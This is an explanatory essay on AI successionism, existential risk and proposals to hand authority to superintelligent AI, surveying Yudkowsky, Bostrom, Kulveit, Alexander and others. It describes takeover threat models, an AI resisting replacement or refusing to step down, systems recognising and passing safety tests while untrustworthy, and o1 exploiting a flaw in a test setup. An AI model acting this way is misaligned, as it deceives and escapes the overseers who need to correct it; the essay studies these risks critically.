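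The best-known quarrel about successionism was between two friends, Larry Page, who then ran Google, and Elon Musk. At Musk's birthday party, Page called him a "specist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species. Fox Business's *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Musk had argued that AI systems without safeguards might replace humans entirely. Walter Isaacson's account in TIME dates the party to 2013, though others put it in 2015.

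Musk has since sounded closer to Page. In a 2014 post that Davis quotes, Musk hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that some readers concluded he was ready to replace humanity. Musk did not say in the post what should happen to people, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he still emphasises the risks of AI.

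Page's charge has some force. If a machine felt as much joy or pain as a person, it would be hard to justify giving its feelings less weight because it ran on silicon. But equal moral status protects humans as well. If happier families want to move into a village, it would be wrong for the mayor to kill the villagers to make room, and refusing to kill them shows no prejudice against the newcomers. Someone can therefore oppose replacement while rejecting speciesism completely.

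The successionist has a stronger argument from numbers. Suppose that ten billion humans could each have a life worth 10 units of wellbeing, and that the same resources could support a trillion digital minds with lives worth 20 units each. The human total is 100 billion units, and the digital total is 200 times as large. If the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, the digital future is much better.

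In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain how such a gap might arise. A digital mind could be cheap to copy and run much faster than a brain, and its designers might give it pleasures more intense than any human's. Shulman and Bostrom call beings that turn resources into wellbeing this efficiently "super-beneficiaries". They compare three futures: humans get all the resources, super-beneficiaries get all of them, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

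For someone who cares only about total wellbeing, a shared future in which humans keep 0.01 percent of resources is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For most humans, it could be nearly as good as owning everything themselves, because the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars and 0.01 percent of them is ten million. So even under the moral theory most favourable to successionism, getting rid of people would add almost nothing. A strict maximiser would still want those ten million stars, but anyone even slightly unsure of that theory has a strong reason to share.

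Other considerations count against replacement even if the successors would have excellent lives. In *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander considered AI systems that were conscious individuals and cared about art and philosophy. He still felt some resistance to replacement, which he explained with a story about an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and settle on Earth. Even if the aliens had rich inner lives and a splendid culture, most people would think humanity had a right to defend itself.

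A critic could say that this reaction evolved because groups that fight back deter later attackers, so people may feel that resistance is right even when it can deter nobody and will only add to the deaths. This is a reasonable doubt about relying on the story once the fleet is on its way. But people are still deciding whether to build AI successors, and they can avoid the conflict by not building them, which kills no one.

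Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024) is a useful corrective to both sides. He worries that people who fear AI may come to see anyone with different values as a threat. If a small difference in values would ruin the future, then other humans are dangerous too, and the same fear would justify taking control from them. He recommends ordinary decency towards beings with different values, such as respecting boundaries, keeping the peace and sharing. By this standard, humans owe decency to AI systems that matter morally, and an AI system that took the world from its inhabitants by force would be doing wrong, however sophisticated it was.

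### Nobody has agreed to it

No population has voted to end itself, and Torres writes that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want any form of digital posthumanity to take over. Successionists do, but it is hard to believe that they are more than a tiny minority. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes hearing people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, though she does not think this view is common even there. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to play "dice with humanity's future", and that he thought this should be a crime.

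Successionists can reply that no generation has asked the previous one for permission. Children abandon their grandparents' religion, and nobody alive in 1700 consented to the world of 2026. Sutton adds that most people have never had much influence over nuclear weapons or their governments. But those generational changes didn't kill the people who came before, whereas replacement by AI could. And if citizens already have too little say over nuclear weapons, that is a reason to give them more say over dangerous technology.

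Requiring everyone to agree would be too strict, because one person could then stop any new technology. A woman can reasonably decide to upload her own mind even if her neighbours disapprove. But she can't consent to her neighbours' deaths on their behalf, and neither could a majority of voters.

Consent would also mean little if people were wrong about what they were agreeing to. Nobody knows whether machines can have experiences. Successors might seem conscious but feel nothing, which in Faggella's terms would be a torch without a flame. If people were 80 percent sure that their successors were conscious and let them replace everyone, there would be a one-in-five chance that machines would calculate and build for billions of years with nobody to enjoy any of it. Leaving humans ten million stars would guard against that outcome while giving up little.

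In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres doubts that humans and posthumans could coexist for long. Torres argues that humans would be useless to posthumans and would consume resources that posthumans could use for "better" purposes, so humanity would soon die out. Torres therefore also counts people who hope to merge with machines or upload their minds as "pro-extinctionists", even when they reject successionism.

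Torres concludes too quickly that humans would go extinct once they were useless to posthumans. People look after elderly parents who will never work again, and they protect whales they have no use for. But people have also driven many species to extinction without meaning to, and whales survive because people chose to stop hunting most of them. Humans in the same position would depend entirely on the posthumans' goodwill. Torres has therefore identified a danger in coexistence, which gives people a reason to secure their share while they can still insist on it.

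### Wanting successors and keeping control

Someone could accept most of the successionists' hopes and still want people to stay in charge for now. She might believe that machine minds can be conscious, that their happiness would matter as much as hers, and that the distant future should belong mostly to them. She would then want to be sure that the first superintelligence was a worthy successor. If it wasn't, people would need to be able to correct or stop it, because otherwise that one mistake could prevent every worthy successor from ever existing.

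A successionist with a cosmic outlook would lose very little, by her own standards, by being cautious. Suppose a good successor civilisation would last a billion years. Waiting a thousand years before creating it would lose one millionth of its value. If the wait raised the chance of getting a good successor by one percentage point, the gain would be at least ten thousand times the loss. She therefore has no reason to hurry for the sake of a few years or decades. The calculation does not prove that people should wait a thousand years, because a war or an accident during that time might lower the chance instead.

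Alexander, for example, describes a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI as "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave" in a passage that Torres quotes. But he wants to give scientists the time and resources to solve the alignment problem first.

Sutton would distrust whoever enforced the delay. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he opposes "centralized control based on fear" and prefers decentralised cooperation. His worry is reasonable, because people who enjoyed being in charge could keep delaying long after a worthy successor was possible. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on what would count as good evidence that an AI has experiences and good goals, and by letting independent scientists judge it. They might still wait too long, but later generations could change that decision, whereas human extinction would be permanent.

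## How could uncontrolled superintelligence close off human futures?

Humanity could permanently lose its future without going extinct. People could live on in comfort but never again have a say in what happens to them. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to prematurely end intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. He classified these risks partly by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, the point at which its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest possible.

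| Class | What happens | How an uncontrolled superintelligence might cause it | Are humans alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out before maturity | It uses the whole planet for its own projects | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A guardian system bans further research and never steps down | Yes |
| Flawed realisation | Maturity comes, but the future falls irreparably short of what was possible | It spends the galaxy on something worthless and keeps some people as pets | Perhaps |

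Bostrom has a fourth class, ruination, for a civilisation that reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, so replacing people with wise and happy machines might not count as an existential catastrophe. It would still close off human futures, because people could no longer reach any of them.

Amadori and colleagues point out that experts who expect humanity to lose control have two different routes in mind. A single system might cooperate until it was strong enough to seize power, or people might cede control gradually as AI systems replaced them in the economy, politics and social life.

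### From alien goals to human deaths

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue for the sudden route in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky was already very pessimistic by then. On April Fool's Day 2022, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The book's argument goes roughly like this:

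1. Developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals by hand, so a system ends up with whatever goals happened to work in training. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar, for example, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence's goals could end up just as far from what its makers wanted.
2. It could achieve almost any such goal better with more matter and energy, and with nobody able to interfere.
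3. It would win a conflict with humanity.
4. It would have no reason of its own to keep people alive, so they would die.

An uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone without intending to, simply by expanding industry. Human industry runs on about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If automated factories doubled that energy use every year, they would use more energy than Earth absorbs from the sun within thirteen years, and their waste heat would warm the planet by about 50 °C. A system that needed no farms or cool air might have no reason to stop. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that living things contain a lot of energy, which a truly indifferent AI could use.

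People dispute every step of this argument. Developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can test a model and retrain it before releasing it. That helps only if the tests reveal the model's real goals, and METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The third link requires the first serious takeover attempt to come from a system strong enough to succeed. If AI improves slowly, a weaker system may try first and fail, which will warn people. But a patient system would wait until it expected to win.

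The second link assumes a system that always seeks more. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this assumption in a 2024 post. He wrote that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Training a system on increasingly hard problems also makes it more persistent. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program to get a secret file, but the program had failed to start. o1 found a flaw in the test setup, used it to launch a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the file.

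The o1 story is good evidence of persistence at a set task, but o1 stopped once it had the file. Yudkowsky's commercial argument is better. Companies have reasons to keep building more ambitious systems, and one such system might be enough to use up everything, even if many modest ones caused no trouble.

*Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* (Kornetzke, 2026) disputes the last step in the argument, from conflict to killing. A superintelligence that saw people as a threat could negotiate with them, deter them, manipulate them or make itself indispensable. It could also leave for the asteroids instead of fighting eight billion people over Earth. It might also treasure the living world for the information it has accumulated over four billion years.

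The information in living things would not necessarily protect them, though, because a system could record every genome before it destroyed the forests. Several of Kornetzke's alternatives would also close off human futures without killing anyone. For example, if a superintelligence succeeded in manipulating people permanently, they would be alive but have no say in what came next.

### What sparing Earth would cost

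The idea that a superintelligence could simply go elsewhere has some arithmetic behind it. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius is the distance d from the Sun to Earth. Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of that sphere, so its share of the light is

πR²/(4πd²) = R²/(4d²)

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for Earth, it would lose less than half a year of the Sun's output over a billion years.

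Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that it protects anyone. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77. He won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Likewise, the small amount of sunlight that Earth needs would matter only to a system that wanted people to live. If it did, people would need very little of the solar system's energy. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

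Readers of Yudkowsky's post replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. If a superintelligence gave away the same share of its resources, that would cover Earth's sunlight about a million times over. But Arnault chooses his own causes, and a random stranger still gets nothing. Humans would not be random strangers to the superintelligence, since they built it and it would have to decide what to do with them. Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligences might care about people a little, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected in the same discussion that Yudkowsky's post does not address such reasons for mercy.

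A superintelligence that cared slightly about keeping humans alive could leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, but it might not spare the planet itself, because sunlight is the smallest part of what it would give up. Earth holds about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so a system that wanted rock and metal would lose far more by leaving it alone. Earth's mines and factories would also be the first ones it could use, and waiting to build others in space might delay it by years.

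A system could also care about the wrong thing. It might value some feature of human brains and copy that feature endlessly, or keep people alive as pets. A little concern for people makes extinction less likely but does much less to prevent a flawed future.

### Protection by law and trade

Because the law restrains everyone, people can live safely among strangers who don't share their values. Robin Hanson applied this idea to robots in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would look for a country with useful work, cheap goods and little crime, and would care less about its inhabitants' values. He thought people should likewise want capable, law-abiding robots and tolerate a wide range of robot values.

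He expected people to have few skills to offer once robots were vastly more capable. People would then be like retirees choosing a country to grow old in, who need their neighbours to respect their savings. If the same law kept the peace among robots and protected human property, people could live comfortably on their investments.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have turned a similar idea into a legal proposal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that present law pushes people and AI systems into conflict. An AI system is its owner's property. An owner whose system shares 40 percent of her goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and the first system has a reason to resist. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. Here is an illustration, with the AI's payoff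 first:

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **AI attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off would not solve this, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful. They would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. People could then, for example, sell a system computing time in return for a cancer treatment. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it.

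Suppose many years of such deals are worth 10 to each side, and an attack ends them. Peace is then worth 13 to each side and a surprise attack is still worth 5 to the attacker, so neither side wants to attack a peaceful partner. An attack is still the best reply to an attack, so the two sides would also need to trust each other not to attack.

With these figures, the protection ends once human goods and services are worth less than 2 to a superintelligence that is certain to win. It gets 5 by attacking, whatever people do, and 3 plus the value of trade by keeping the peace, so below that threshold it has a reason to attack.

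Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume, even after machines are better at every task. Their reason is comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky explains with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods.

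This proves that trading is better than ignoring each other, but not that it is better than taking the other side's resources. If people on a piece of land could sell a superintelligence services worth $10 a year, and it could earn $1,000 a year by covering the land with computers, it would lose $990 a year by leaving them there. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and many were slaughtered.

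Once people have nothing to offer or threaten, their protection depends entirely on Hanson's condition that the machines need the same law for themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the view that a powerful AI would take people's property whenever it was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever its owners could produce, but becomes somewhat more favorable to Hanson's idea. If thousands of rival AI systems relied on property rights, a theft from people might make each system wonder whether it would be next.

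Superintelligent systems could also agree on a law that left people out. European settlers in North America had courts that protected them from one another while their governments took land from Native Americans, and these seizures did not lead the settlers to conclude that their own land titles were worthless. A single system with no rivals would not need a law among equals. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that it might still spare its makers to show any alien superintelligence it met later that it could be trusted, but nobody knows whether such aliens exist or would care.

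Law and trade could help most while AI systems still need people, and people could use that period to improve their methods of control. Legal rights would also let AI systems accumulate wealth, and a system could outwit people in one lawful contract after another until it owned almost everything.

### Losing control with no rebellion

People could lose their influence even if every AI system obeyed the law and did what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies now serve people partly because people have some explicit control through voting and shopping. Less visibly, economies, cultures and states can't neglect people entirely because they need human work and cooperation, a need that AI could remove.

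About 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 percent of spending. Shops stock coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose to competitors that don't, and the money that went to wages will go elsewhere.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. As an example of relative disempowerment, suppose that people now receive all the income in an economy, and that over the next thirty years the economy grows by 20 percent a year while human income grows by 3 percent. People would end up with more than twice their original income, but only about 1 percent of the total. They might be happy with their new houses and medicines and not notice that most production no longer has anything to do with them.

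It becomes absolute when people can't afford what they need. If AI companies bid up the price of land by 10 percent a year over the same period, people's doubled incomes will buy only a seventh as much land as before. People might then be unable to afford food and housing, even if entertainment is almost free.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way, because an ideology that ruined its followers eventually had none left. AI systems can now write, select and spread ideas too, so a harmful idea might survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a short prompt can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

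States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Governments that get their money from oil need less tax from their citizens and often give them less say. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI police might also give its citizens less say. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to explain problems, draft laws and carry them out.

One institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If wages disappeared, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens who once financed the state would then depend on it, and it would have less reason to listen to them. Companies could also spend part of their growing profits on lobbying against the tax. Competition between countries would put any country that held back at a disadvantage.

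Even if every AI system in this scenario had a working off switch, a country that relied on AI for its food, defence and pensions could not shut the systems down without endangering all three. People would therefore lose the practical ability to stop the systems as a whole, even without a conflict. Aligning each system with its user would not prevent this, since the user might be a company that wanted to replace its staff. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, though they suggest measuring it, such as by tracking AI's share of national income and of major corporate decisions.

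In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds the scenario unlikely as described because almost nobody in it fights back. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening, organise and change course. Jedlička expects strikes, political movements and different choices in different countries, and thinks that merely expecting a technological singularity could cause social upheaval before one arrived.

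He is right that a smooth decline is improbable, but opposition needs leverage. A strike works while the employer needs the strikers, and a mass protest works better if some soldiers refuse to shoot. Resistance that could change the outcome in the early years might achieve nothing once machines replace both workers and soldiers. Conflict therefore makes the outcome less certain and early action more important.

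### What experts expect

The newest survey of AI researchers found that more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This doesn't show that they expect extinction, since a researcher could support a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks.

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants, of whom 1,321 answered a question about how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. The mean is much higher because a minority gave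 very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of participants, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

These answers predate the AI agents of 2026, and the question combined deaths with disempowerment, so we can't tell from the results which of Bostrom's classes the researchers feared. The results also depend on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a nearly identical question, the mean was 50.5 percent, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend such an event. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about distant catastrophes distracts from discrimination, lost privacy and other harms that AI already causes.

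Individual researchers have recently given higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 percent with no time limit, and that OpenAI's Marcus Williams puts it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's head of alignment science put it at more than 10 percent within a decade. If the risk were the same every year, 70 percent in three years would mean about 33 percent a year, and 10 percent in ten years would mean about 1 percent a year. Christiano gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he told the public in September that he sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

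Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. The objection is fair, since there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate how often it kills its makers. The figures also change easily when people repeat them. Shendruk's article changes the Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" to a risk "by 2030".

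Judgments made without data can still be reasonable. They differ so much partly because the chain from alien goals to human deaths has four links, whose probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each link a 95 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at 81 percent for the whole chain. Someone who gives each link 60 percent ends up at 13 percent, even though both people think every link is more likely than not. Knowing which link they disagree about is more useful than averaging their answers.

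### What the risk would buy

Even a small risk of extinction needs a large benefit to justify it. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, questions whether enthusiasts have shown that superintelligence offers one. It argues that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better, since bats and chimpanzees are each good at what their own lives require. A machine with every mental ability at its maximum might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its answers might come too late to help with climate change. A useful system would need abilities suited to human problems, but according to the chapter, enthusiasts seldom explain how those abilities would end poverty or global warming.

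Its doubts about how far current methods can go have held up poorly. By late 2026, the best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. The question about benefits still stands. People already have vaccines and solar panels, but cost or politics often prevents their use. A superintelligence might invent cheaper ones, but it could make governments cooperate only by persuading or overruling them, and overruling them is the loss of control that people fear.

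The enthusiasts have a stronger argument when it comes to medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, delaying it by seven years would mean about 420 million more deaths. A 5 percent risk of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 400 million expected deaths. Someone who counted only people alive today might therefore accept that risk to avoid a seven-year delay, unless the delay would make the system much safer.

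The comparison changes once it includes future people. Those who died during the delay would leave behind children and a world that could still build superintelligence later, whereas extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after, perhaps for millions of years. The calculation also counts every death that superintelligence might prevent as a benefit of building it, including deaths that weaker AI and ordinary medicine could have prevented.

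## Should people hand control to a trusted superintelligence by choice?

People might also give up control on purpose. If they had excellent reasons to trust a superintelligence, they might decide that it would run some things, or everything, better than they could. A handover is a deliberate transfer of lasting authority from people to AI systems. The system that received the authority would be aligned with people but no longer under their control.

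By November 2026, people in Silicon Valley were calling support for this idea "handoverism". Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* had distinguished it from successionism in October. According to Michael Parekh's *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026), successionists want AI to rule even if it overrides human interests, while handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AI systems in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

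### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky gave an early and very ambitious version of the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligence work out what humanity would want under better conditions, so that its programmers would not impose their own values on everyone else. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this will give Fred box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

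For humanity as a whole, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The system models people as they are now, with their mistaken beliefs and conflicting wishes.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.
3. It judges how far to rely on each result. A wish counts for less if the prediction is uncertain, if the person would still be contradicting themselves, or if the wish is so far from their present thinking that nobody could easily explain it to them.
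4. It acts where the remaining wishes agree. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing about one particular future, so a strong, clear objection from a minority might outweigh a mild and muddled preference of the majority.

Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure, which could replace itself if the extrapolated wishes called for something else. He also considered a "last judge", a person who would look at the planned outcome once and could veto it but not change it. Apart from that veto, people would set the goals once and then lose the power to intervene. He later wrote that nobody should try this procedure with the first advanced AI they build.

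Conitzer's worry about the ants also applies here. A person who had thought for ten thousand years might be a different person, and the result might depend on what they had learned first. Someone also has to decide whose wishes the system extrapolates, and whether to include babies, animals or future generations.

The wishes might conflict even if everyone knew everything. Suppose humanity splits into three equal groups that rank three futures from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever future is chosen, a majority prefers another. Yudkowsky's system would leave such matters alone, but doing so can also decide a matter, such as whether anyone may make a billion copies of their own mind.

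The hardest problem is checking the result. Both a working system and a failed one would sometimes tell people they were wrong about what they wanted. If a system announced that humanity, on reflection, would prefer to stop having children, public outrage would not show whether the system had worked, and the last judge would have the same difficulty telling.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted possible systems by what people would let them do. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out an order and waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-term goals. A health minister could ask an oracle which molecule to test, or order a genie to develop a treatment for dementia. She could also make a sovereign responsible for human health and let it decide what that required, which might include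 rebuilding cities or banning cigarettes.

Coherent extrapolated volition is one goal people could give a sovereign. Bostrom also discussed telling it to do whatever is morally right. People might not enjoy the result, since morality might require them to give up everything for beings who would use it better. As one compromise, he considered having the sovereign follow humanity's extrapolated wishes as long as that is morally permissible.

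A sovereign does not take orders. This gives it one clear advantage over a genie, because nobody can order it to set up a dictatorship, but it also means that nobody can order it to stop. Bostrom thought the difference in safety was smaller than it looks, because a genie with bad goals would not wait for its next order.

### Alexander's five forms

Alexander's essay treats the state as a provider of services. People want safe streets, sound money and hospitals that work, and most don't mind if someone else provides them. On this view, if an aligned AI system could provide these services much better than any government, it would be odd to refuse just because it isn't human.

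The comparison is persuasive for hospitals but less so for the state. A customer who dislikes one provider can go to another, and courts settle billing disputes. A superintelligence with lasting authority would be the only provider and might also run the courts. States also decide what counts as good service when citizens disagree, for example about how much liberty to give up for safer streets.

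Alexander describes five forms of handover, ranging from a limited guardian to an AI free to arrange the world. Parekh lists them as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Most of the names are political, so they give a fair idea of how each form would divide authority. The table shows what each name implies.

| Form | Where the name comes from | What the AI would decide | Could people take the authority back? |
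|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Turkey's army, which saw itself as guardian of Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 | When elected leaders have broken the founding principles | They keep everyday government, but the guardian might treat an attempt to abolish it as a breach |
| President Claude | The head of an executive, here Anthropic's AI model | How to carry out the laws | Yes, if its term ends and it leaves |
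| Parliament of Angels | A legislature with better members | What the laws are | Only if citizens can dismiss the members |
| Night Watchman | The minimal state of libertarian theory, which stops violence, theft and fraud | When to use force | They keep most other decisions, but the watchman would have all the force |
| God | A being with unlimited power | Everything | Only if it agrees |

How much an AI decides is separate from whether people can take back control. An AI with a night watchman's narrow job could be impossible to dismiss, while one with a president's broad powers might give them up without resistance after four years. Turkey's civilians eventually reduced their army's power, but its generals needed recruits and budgets, and they grew old. A software guardian would not need either, and it would not age.

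Suppose citizens have put an AI in charge and vote to remove it, and the AI is certain that they are making a terrible mistake. If it steps down anyway, it is corrigible, meaning that it accepts human correction, and people have delegated a great deal of work without losing control. If it stays on for their own good, they have lost control, however kind it is. Supporters of handover have to say which outcome they want. Many of the arguments for trusting an AI's superior judgment also support letting it refuse to step down.

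### Handing over in stages

Society need not hand over all control at once. *AI 2040*, a proposal by some prominent members of the AI safety community, is the most concrete account of handover, according to Teslo. It is probably what Alexander calls "Plan A", a strategy that involves slowing AI development. If so, handover would come after a slower process than today's race, with more time to test the systems that would receive authority.

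Handing over control in stages would let people gain experience of an AI system while keeping any harm to a level they could bear. A country could let the system run its hospitals for ten years, compare the results with those of its neighbours, and let it run schools too only if the results were good.

A country can keep the legal right to reverse a stage of the handover but lose the ability to do it. Suppose it stops training doctors when the AI takes over its hospitals. If careers last forty years and doctors' ages are evenly spread, half of them will have retired after twenty years and all of them after forty. Parliament could still vote to take the hospitals back, but nobody would be able to run them. The country would therefore need to keep paying for skills it rarely used, as it does with an army in peacetime, and each successful year would make the expense harder to defend. Without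 such spending, a staged handover could end in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

A good record in the early stages of handing over control is also weaker evidence than it seems that the last stage would be safe, because a system that wanted unlimited authority would have every reason to run the hospitals well.

### Self-determination, consent and trust

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large companies. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred another outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and benevolent rule was much better than his worst fear, that "we might all die". Teslo has found similar thinking common in San Francisco, and replies that even benevolent rule by an AI looks closer to a dystopia.

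Her main objection is that people would lose self-determination. They would live in comfort but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation, and she finds it difficult to see what democracy would mean then. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another. For example, a nurse whose patients all preferred a machine might miss being needed, even if she were safe and rich.

Someone who favors a handover could answer that choosing a ruler is itself an act of self-determination. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a similar argument about a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill thought people should respect a man's choices because they value his freedom, and that this reason no longer applies when the choice would end his freedom for good. The analogy is imperfect, because a benevolent AI might leave people free in most of their daily lives. But it still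 counts against making a handover irrevocable, especially because that would bind people who are not yet born and never chose it.

Teslo also asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. A vote in one country would not be enough if the superintelligence could affect every other country. A worldwide vote would be fairer, though nobody has ever held one, and it would still leave a minority under a ruler it had rejected. People could reduce the problem by handing over only the control they were entitled to give. A town might let an AI system run its buses, for example, without giving it authority over anyone else's services or armies.

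Her third objection concerns how anyone could determine that the AI was benevolent. In Alexander's most extreme version, people who have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned could simply ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Nearly all the difficulty is in determining whether the AI is fully aligned.

Suppose half of the systems that developers might build are trustworthy, trustworthy systems always pass the tests, and the tests catch 80 percent of the others. A system that passes is then about 83 percent likely to be trustworthy. If bad systems can recognise most of the tests, and the tests catch only 10 percent of bad systems as a result, the figure falls to about 53 percent, barely above the original 50 percent. Further tests help only if they would catch bad systems that the earlier ones missed. An 83 percent chance might be good enough for a system running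 a town's bus network, because the town could dismiss it if it went wrong. An irrevocable handover at the same odds would carry a one-in-six chance of permanent disaster.

### How many people want this?

Public opinion seems to be strongly against handover, at least in its extreme form. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a recent poll in which a large majority would reject a carefree life as well-cared-for pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. A percentage and a sample size would be more informative than "a large majority", and the word "pets" probably put some people off by itself. People who rejected that life might still accept a more limited handover, such as an AI night watchman or an AI system that set interest rates and answered to parliament. A better poll would describe each form neutrally and ask separately whether people would want it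 if they could reverse it.

In the AI safety community, the most quoted figure is Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of those outside the companies hold some version of the view. She thinks the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published the essay, and the people she met there were not a random sample.

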